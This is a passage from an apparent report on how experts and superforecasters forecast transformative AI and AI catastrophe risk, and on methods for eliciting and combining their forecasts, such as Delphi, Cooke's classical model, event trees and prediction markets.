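| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Here too the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this time it made them less accurate. Different specialists may have driven the results in the two fields, so this only hints that the experts were optimistic in general. Such optimism would explain how they could be more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but about equally accurate overall. Optimism might have produced the experts' better results on the four AI questions, so planners have less reason to trust AI experts because of those results.

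### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute wanted to know more than who was best at predicting test scores. Its participants disagreed sharply about whether AI might kill large numbers of people this century, and good short-term forecasts might have shown whose view to trust. Hadshar gives these medians for 2100:

| AI causes by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
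| Human extinction, or a population below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared these views with accuracy on the 38 questions and found no consistent relationship, with all correlations close to zero. The best short-term forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the worst.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is unrelated to views on the risk, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, but skill explained only a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck the rest. The institute would then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, and would fail to detect the relationship about half the time.

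For questions about dates after 2030, the institute paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, though that group had only five people. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar suggests, this may be because they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

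Disagreement about when AGI will come does not explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume AGI by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, down from nine, so the two groups must also disagree about what AGI would do.

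Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. One participant later blamed the format, saying he had never had a good exchange on such complex subjects in a comment thread. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his reasoning in the meantime.

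Who took part may matter as much as what they forecast. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. An expert who thought the subject far-fetched would have had little reason to join, or to stay for four months.

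Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose timeline Epoch's researchers rated highly, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2% under a different definition, but definitions alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Only 13 people took part in Samotsvety's forecast.

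More evidence will come in 2030, when the next large set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Experts against a trend line

A planner doesn't need experts if a formula gives her an equally good forecast. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm.

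The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

These results cover all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI. The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose fast. Extrapolating the trend might have worked well or badly on them, depending on which past scores the forecaster used.

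Forecasts of computing costs allow a closer comparison. The tournament's superforecasters estimated several inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, including how fast the price of computing would fall and how much developers would spend on their largest training runs. Cotra had projected these herself, partly by extending past trends. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two sets of forecasts, both were already wrong about the price of computing, but Cotra's was certain to end up closer, and the true price was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. The superforecasters were also wrong about the most expensive training run by 2024, though it was too early to say whether Cotra's figure for 2025 would be more accurate.

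Errors in these inputs matter because they accumulate. Replacing Cotra's estimates with the superforecasters' moved her model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Cotra used judgement to choose and adjust her trends, so her success in forecasting price supports informed modelling more than simple extrapolation.

Evidence from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, is more favourable to human forecasters. Metaculus analysed all its AI questions and found that its two combined forecasts robustly outperformed naive baselines. One is a median that takes account of when people forecast, and the other gives more weight to people with better records. But participants choose to take part and need no expertise, and a naive baseline can be much easier to beat than a well-chosen trend.

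There seems to be no published contest in which AI experts and simple extrapolation answered the same questions about AI, so the claim that experts improve on a trend line is plausible but untested. Such a contest would not be hard to run. An organiser could fix a rule for extending each trend, publish the resulting forecasts for the next six months, ask experts for theirs, and repeat this until there were enough results to compare.

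### What thousands of AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. The median forecast was 2047.

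In 2016 the equivalent date was 2061. Sarma and colleagues put the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys at 13 years, so the 2022 figure was about 2060, almost the same as in 2016. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and is probably part of the reason for the shift. AI Impacts' next survey, fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave 2042.

Nobody can score any of these dates yet, but the revisions to them are informative. A forecaster who has taken account of everything she knows should be as likely to revise her date later as earlier. All three revisions here were towards earlier dates, which is weak evidence that researchers kept underestimating progress. However, three revisions could all go the same way by luck, and the respondents were not the same each time.

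Small changes in wording can also look like changes of opinion. A 2019 survey altered many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts warned against comparing many of the 2019 results with its own. In a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of the 2019 team replied that the 2016 participants had received exactly the same question again. Repeating a question to the same people is the better way to measure whether they have changed their minds.

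The most striking effect of wording is within the 2023 survey. Researchers also answered a question about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would justify some delay, but respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

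On that reading the two questions are nearly the same. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation that way too. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and office work, while "every occupation" makes them think of a plumber or a nurse. Depending on which question they cited, a journalist could truthfully report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people in 24 years or in 93.

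Sarma and colleagues also report that the framing of a question can move answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A researcher might be asked how likely something is within 20 years, or in what year its chance will reach 50%. Few people have beliefs about the 2040s that are settled enough to give consistent answers to both questions.

The tournament's superforecasters also gave very different answers about "powerful AI" depending on how the question defined it. They gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", which meant a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Yet in the later survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when the organisers defined it as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly.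 They gave 3.75% when the organisers asked about a year in which the world economy grew to 15% above its previous peak. These are different events, so the answers may well be consistent.

Risk estimates can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk that were about one millionth of those from people who answered in percentages. The examples shown with the question may have caused some of this difference. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had usually thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could greatly change the experts' figures.

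### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported when the panel expected AGI, defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

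The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, but both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked first how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. An expert who gave the median answer to both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misstate her view.

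Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts this time, whereas in 2022 they had been more sceptical. They also expected AI to beat top human forecasters on one benchmark sooner than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's median forecasts, which were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the figures are the institute's.

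Early results suggest that the panel may be underestimating AI progress, as the tournament's participants did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert had substantially underestimated progress. The panel's forecasts of time horizons will be harder to grade, since METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

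Some specialists have instead predicted faster progress than has occurred. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate much of their own research during 2027. They later compared its predictions with events and judged that progress was about 65 to 75% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace stayed constant, a development that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 32 to 37 months. This estimate calls for some caution because they graded their own work, although they had little to gain by finding that their predictions had been too fast.

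A scenario is one specific story, so its writers can find it plausible without expecting every date to be right. *AI 2027* still shows that the tournament's errors don't justify a general rule for correcting experts. Someone who concluded from the olympiad result that forecasts always underestimate the speed of AI progress, and made every date in *AI 2027* earlier, would have made its forecasts worse.

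## Methods for eliciting and combining expert forecasts

Combining several people's forecasts usually gives a better one, as it did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though no simple rule will correct experts' forecasts of AI. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, as long as the forecasters don't all make the same mistake.

After recruiting experts, an organiser must decide whether to show them each other's answers, whether to give more weight to those who do well on a test, and whether to ask for the final probability directly or break the question into steps. She must also choose a formula for combining the answers, and that choice alone can change the result fivefold.

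### Delphi

In an ordinary meeting, a senior professor may speak first and her junior colleagues may keep their doubts to themselves. Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s so that experts could learn from each other without that pressure. It works like this:

1. A facilitator recruits a panel and sends every member the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, ideally with reasons.
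3. The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers.
4. The experts answer again, and may keep or change what they said before.
5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle, then averages those from the last round.

The experts never meet, so they rely on the facilitator to pass on anything important. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, much of the method's success depends on how well the facilitator does this.

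Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of getting judgements from a group. In twelve studies, Delphi was more accurate than averaging the opinions of people who had no contact with each other. It was less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate five times, less accurate once and tied twice.

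If Delphi were no better than averaging, and each of the 14 decided comparisons were a fair coin toss, it would win 12 or more only about 0.6% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats group discussion is weaker, since it would win five or more of six comparisons 11% of the time by luck. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods, so an organiser who already uses one of those has little reason to switch to Delphi.

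Goodwin and Wright report that the same two researchers also tested what makes Delphi work. One group revised its forecasts with no feedback, a second saw the panel's median and range, and a third saw other members' reasons along with their numbers. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but their changes tended to reduce the error, while the other groups' changes did not generally help. An expert who disagrees with the panel and sees only its median of 2045 can't tell whether the other members noticed something she missed.

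In most real Delphi panels, the experts have exchanged only numbers. Organisers often ask for many forecasts at once, which leaves the experts little time to explain each one.

Many of the experiments used students and simplified versions of Delphi. Goodwin and Wright think this makes the results more impressive, because both features should have weakened the method. However, students may also be easier to persuade than experts. A student with no firm view can accept a good argument more readily than a researcher who has said for ten years that AGI is close and has a reputation to protect. Most real panels also forecast 20 to 25 years ahead, much too long for an experimenter to wait for the answers. The experiments therefore support Delphi for improving a group's judgement on questions that someone can check, but provide much less evidence about its use for transformative AI.

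### A Delphi on the risks of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. To qualify, an expert needed either three substantial research contributions or two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government agency. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

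For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and each other's anonymous reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

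The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks rated most severe.

| Risk | No new efforts | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

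With no new efforts, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. But "catastrophic" covered very different events. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If an expert added up losses over time, a risk that cost $25 billion a year would pass the financial threshold in just over four years. Reporting a 21% estimate as a 21% chance of a million deaths would be a misreading of the study.

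The probabilities also can't simply be combined, because the risks overlap and share causes. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the joint probability.

The experts still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe after the Delphi process. The researchers tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly at the median. The panel often reached consensus on ratings at the extremes of the scale, such as rating developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

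The experts' written reasons showed that one question was badly framed. The survey asked how severe the risks to the welfare of AI systems might be, but its scale described only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. The experts' comments showed they had struggled to apply it, so Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main figures. If the panel had exchanged only numbers, the low ratings could have been mistaken for a considered view that AI welfare doesn't matter.

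Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were specialists in AI risk without tested records as forecasters. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, and experts rated the areas they worked in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Another round of feedback would not correct either bias, since the whole panel could share it. The five-year forecast period ends in September 2030, when researchers will be able to compare some of the forecasts with events.

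### Cooke's classical model

Delphi gives every expert the same weight in the final average. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, designed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who pass a test. Experts answer the questions the organiser needs answered, along with seed questions, whose answers she already knows or will soon know.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These numbers form four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside her range, and the other nine should split evenly around her middle number.

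Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for scoring an expert's calibration. If N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have, the organiser adds up over the four intervals:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

For an expert whose true values fell 1, 4, 4, 1 across the intervals, this is

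T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89

The organiser then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert T into a probability, which is the calibration score. This score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

| True values in each interval | Outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
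|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

The expert in the last row was badly overconfident. She was 90% sure of each range, but eight of the ten true values fell outside.

An expert could avoid that result by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates her probability in a narrow range. Suppose the plausible values for a question run from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an information score of 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 gets 0.23. The organiser averages each expert's information scores over the seed questions and multiplies the average by her calibration score to get her weight. The organiser may also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

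Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than informativeness does. The two information scores differ by a factor of five, while the calibration scores in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 160,000. If the experts in the first three rows were equally informative, they would get 89%, 11% and 0.2% of the weight, so the combined forecast would mostly reflect the first expert's judgement.

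### Does weighting experts work?

Cooke's test shows that overconfidence is common. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. An organiser who picked a single expert without testing her would probably have chosen a poorly calibrated one.

Early evidence for Cooke's weights was less convincing than it looked. His weighted forecasts scored higher than equally weighted ones in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the score was the product of calibration and information, the same measure Cooke uses to set the weights. The organisers had also scored the forecasts on the same seed questions they had used to choose the weights, which could make any weighting method look good.

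Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, addressed the second problem using 49 later studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They repeatedly set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts outperformed equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Their average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they were more informative, which more than made up for the difference.

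They also checked whether the differences in experts' performance on the seed questions were just luck. If so, randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel should produce equally large differences. It didn't, so some experts were better than others at these questions.

Comparing errors in the experts' central estimates tests Cooke's method without using his own scoring measure. Averaging the experts' middle numbers gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as his weighted method did, and 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median. The equal-weight combination's errors were therefore about 1.13 times as large as those of Cooke's method (1.65/1.46), so the weights accounted for only a small part of the improvement. An organiser could get most of the benefit without seed questions by asking each expert for a range and combining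 the ranges as distributions with equal weights.

Another objection is that the calibration score may reward an expert for misstating her beliefs because, Calleo reports, it is not a proper scoring rule, unlike the Brier score. Ten seed questions may also be too few to compare experts' calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

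Calleo objects that the formula assumes seed questions are independent, when several may have a common cause. This objection is especially relevant to AI. In his simulations, the standard method rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies with such links, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. His verdicts on individual experts, however, depended on how he modelled the links.

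If an organiser used ten AI benchmarks as seed questions, one unexpectedly good model could push all ten scores above an expert's ranges. That expert would get almost no weight because of a single mistake. Another could get nearly all the weight because she had been lucky about that model.

### Seed questions for transformative AI

Cooke's method has informed decisions about nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food poisoning. In these fields an organiser can find seed questions that resemble the real ones. For example, an organiser can ask an expert on food poisoning how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Answering this draws on much the same knowledge as estimating how many people will catch salmonella from beef.

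It is much harder to find seed questions that resemble the arrival of transformative AI. These are some possibilities:

- **Next year's benchmark scores.** AI researchers know this subject and would soon learn the answers. But the questions would not test whether they can judge how better scores translate into changes in the economy.
- **Next year's use of AI by companies.** These questions are about economic effects, but a small change over one year may have little in common with a transformation over twenty.
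- **The spread of past technologies.** An organiser could ask how long electric motors took to replace steam engines in factories. This comes closer to the scale of transformative AI, but a machine-learning researcher might do badly because she knows little history, and she could still understand AI very well.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives another reason to doubt the value of weighting forecasters by their short-term accuracy. Participants' short-term accuracy had no consistent relationship with their views on long-term risk, so weighting by it would probably have changed the group's estimate of that risk only slightly, or mostly by chance.

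Seed questions could still help identify overconfidence. If eight of an expert's ten ranges for next year's benchmark scores miss the true values, nobody should rely on her narrow range for the date of transformative AI. An expert who does well has shown that she can judge her uncertainty about the near future, which is a good sign but doesn't justify giving her 89% of the weight on a question about the 2040s.

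### Breaking a forecast into steps

Experts may find a large question easier to answer if it is split into smaller ones. Goodwin and Wright note that people have trouble telling a probability of 0.00001 from one of 0.0000001. But people may be able to judge the more common events that would have to happen before a rare one. Some of these events may have enough past cases for a statistical estimate.

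An event tree starts from one event and branches into what could happen next, while a fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to use these trees on a large scale.

Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is that criminals will use AI to cause a long national blackout this year. An expert might follow one path through an event tree:

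- Criminals obtain an AI system that can plan the attack: 50%
- If they obtain one, they attack the grid: 20%
- If they attack, they get into its control systems: 10%
- If they get in, operators take more than a week to restore power: 5%

Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which matters because attackers skilled enough to break in may also be good at hindering repairs.

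The government can now see where the experts disagree. Grid operators may have records of how long repairs take, but nobody has much data on what criminals will do with new AI systems, so the government should collect more evidence on criminal use. Goodwin and Wright add that writing down the steps makes people state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. Some experts may dislike the method for that reason.

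Small errors in the steps also multiply. If the expert's estimate for each step were half the true probability, the true answer would be 16 times as high, or 0.8%. The path is also only one way the blackout could happen. A hostile government might attack the grid, or an electricity company's own AI system might shut it down by mistake. Unless the experts think of every important path, their total will be too low.

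Jackson and colleagues think this is a serious problem for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they know its parts and its purpose. An AI system that people use for everything from writing software to giving medical advice can fail in ways that nobody listed, and the error may not be obvious from its output.

One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. Experts can update the whole network when they learn something new, such as the result of a safety test. But for a yes/no event that depends on five other yes/no events, they have to estimate 32 probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes. Few experts could give 32 well-calibrated probabilities for a single event in the future of AI.

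### Judgmental distillation mapping

Gruetzemacher's judgmental distillation mapping applies decomposition to forecasts of dates. A team of forecasters "distils" the experts' answers into a map in which each point is a technology and each arrow shows that one technology contributes to another. He expected a typical map to have six to twenty points.

The points at the start of the map are technologies near enough to forecast with established methods, such as Delphi. For each of these, the team needs a range of possible dates and their probabilities. The team then uses a simulation to date the later technologies, rather than asking anyone for those dates directly. In each run, a computer picks a date at random for each early technology, according to its probabilities, and follows the arrows to work out when the later ones would arrive. After thousands of runs, the team has a probability distribution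 for the arrival date of every technology on the map.

Suppose technology C arrives two years after researchers have both A and B. The experts think A will arrive in 2028 or 2032, and B in 2029 or 2035, with equal chances in each case. If the dates of A and B are independent, there are four equally likely results:

| A arrives | B arrives | C arrives if it needs both | C arrives if it needs either |
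|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 2028 | 2035 | 2037 | 2030 |
| 2032 | 2029 | 2034 | 2031 |
| 2032 | 2035 | 2037 | 2034 |

If C needs both A and B, it has a 50% chance of arriving in 2037, and its average date is late 2034. A forecaster who used only the average dates, 2030 for A and 2032 for B, would have expected C in 2034. The simulation avoids this error. The error grows when a technology needs many others, because a delay in any of them delays that technology.

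The last column shows how much the arrows affect C's date. If researchers could build C from either A or B, its average date would be early 2031, about three and a half years sooner, with the same forecasts for A and B. The experts who draw the map therefore influence the date as much as those who forecast the early technologies, and may have less evidence, since nobody knows which technologies transformative AI would need.

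Gruetzemacher designed his method partly to handle this uncertainty. A map can include several routes to transformative AI, and the team can redraw it as experts learn more. But the map in his 2019 paper uses random dates to show what a result might look like, so it can't be used to judge the method's accuracy. The team could start testing the method by recording the forecast dates for the earliest technologies and checking each forecast when its date arrives.

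### Choosing a pooling rule

Suppose two experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and one says 10% while the other says 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, and taking the square root:

- 10% is odds of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111
- 0.1% is odds of 0.001/0.999 = 0.001
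- √(0.111 × 0.001) = 0.0105, which is a probability of about 1%

The table shows what happens with larger panels.

| Panel's answers | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10%, 0.1% and 0.0001% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Eight answers of 5% and two of 80% | 20% | 5% | 11% |

The average makes sense if the organiser thinks that one of the two experts has the right model of the world but can't tell which one. The true figure is then equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, so the combined probability is about 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same figure and each could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

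The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. If both experts learn something that should triple the odds, the combined odds triple too, whereas with the ordinary average the result depends on whether the organiser combines the forecasts before or after the update. However, a single extreme sceptic can dominate the geometric mean. In the second row, adding someone who says 0.0001% divides it by about 20 but reduces the average by only a third. If she had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said.

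A few very high answers can raise an average a lot. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, and their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a typical expert may have put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities below the average of 21.5%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported medians, which a few extreme answers hardly affect. Some of the gap between the two sets of risk estimates may therefore come from the choice between averages and medians, although their definitions of catastrophe also differ greatly.

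Pooling dates or quantities raises a similar problem. If one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2060 and 2080, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2044 to 2056. Neither expert thinks AGI is likely to arrive in those years, and the combined range hides their disagreement. Cooke and colleagues call this method a "rather severe mistake", though they note that other researchers have recommended it. They prefer to average the probabilities, which puts about half the probability around 2030 and half around 2070.

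Their salmonella question shows how large the effect can be. The true number of contaminated beef samples was 200. The average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but when the researchers combined the experts' full distributions, the middle of the combined distribution was close to 200.

No rule for combining forecasts is best for every panel, so an organiser should choose one before she sees the answers, or she could pick whichever gives the result she wants. She should also publish the individual forecasts so that readers can try other rules.

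### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders combine their own forecasts by buying and selling contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, the traders as a group seem to give the event about a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes up the price.

Goodwin and Wright report that prediction markets have forecast accurately and respond quickly to news. Most of the successes involved a small set of possible outcomes, such as the winner of an election or an Oscar. There is less evidence that markets give well-calibrated probabilities for rare events. Traders also don't have to share their reasons, so they can't correct each other's thinking as members of a Delphi panel can.

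Prediction markets are a poor way to forecast transformative AI because traders would have to wait so long for their money. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2050, and a contract pays $1 on that date if it has arrived. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would turn $1 into $2.56 over 24 years, so she should pay only about 20 cents for the contract, even though it will pay 50 cents on average. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the chance was 20%. Paying interest on traders' money could fix this, but transformative AI might also change what money is worth.

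There is no such fix for contracts on human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to collect the winnings, so the contract is worthless even to someone who is sure it will happen. Its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. A lesser catastrophe could also close the exchange or bankrupt whoever owed the money.

Prediction markets suit questions about AI that can be settled within a year or so, such as whether a system will reach a given benchmark score by next June. A forecasting team could use market prices to estimate dates and probabilities for the earliest technologies on Gruetzemacher's map, but it would still need experts to draw the arrows between technologies.

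## The cost of depending on scarce experts

Delphi, Cooke's classical model and Gruetzemacher's maps all depend on experts in the subject, and demand for them is growing. As Jackson and colleagues point out, developers of the most advanced models are expected to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code doesn't define those methods. Developers can't make most of those estimates from past data, so they will often have to ask experts.

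### Why so few people qualify

Suppose a government wants to know how much a new AI system would raise an amateur hacker's chance of breaking into a hospital's network. The answer depends on both how break-ins work and what the system can do. A security specialist may never have tried to get an AI system to help with a break-in, and an AI researcher may never have studied a real attack, so each would have to guess at part of the answer.

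Jackson and colleagues discussed this problem at a workshop with 22 experts on modelling AI risks. The participants thought that meaningful estimates required knowledge of both AI development and a field such as biology or cyber security. They thought specialists in such fields were scarce, and those who also understood AI development rarer still, though this was informed opinion rather than the result of a count. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems work in practice.

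A few requirements that are hard to drop can reduce a large pool of experts to a small panel. In a hypothetical case, 500 people know enough about attacks on hospital networks. If one in ten also understands current AI systems, 50 remain. If half of those are free to discuss what they know, 25 remain. If a third of those have the time and agree to take part, the organiser has a panel of eight.

Some people already contribute to more than one study of AI risk. Four of the workshop paper's eleven authors also co-authored the 2025 Delphi study on AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, and many of that study's authors served on its panel. When two expert studies reach similar conclusions, readers should therefore check how many people contributed to both before treating them as separate evidence.

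Secrecy shrinks the pool of experts further in biology and cyber security, because details that would improve an expert's estimate might also help an attacker. The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see a risk model's broad findings and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and numbers. How much each body saw could depend on its security clearance or legal mandate.

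Tiered disclosure protects the information but makes panels harder to run. Suppose an organiser recruits ten biologists, only three of whom are cleared to see an AI system's test results. She can ask all ten, leaving seven to answer without the best evidence, or settle for a panel of three who can't explain their answers to outsiders. This would be a particular problem for a Delphi, because its members improve their forecasts mainly by reading each other's reasons.

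Developers may also keep useful information to themselves for fear of being sued. A company that reveals a risk before it has a fix could face legal action or damage to its reputation. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report such risks in good faith.

### What an elicitation costs

Formal elicitations tend to use small panels. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues re-examined averaged about 11 experts and 12 seed questions each. The experts had to spend time on the seed questions, although their answers to these did not directly provide information the organiser needed.

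Forecasting exercises on AI have used more people. The table includes the human baseline for *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast.

| Exercise | Participants | Duration | Work for each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | June to October | Typically dozens of hours |
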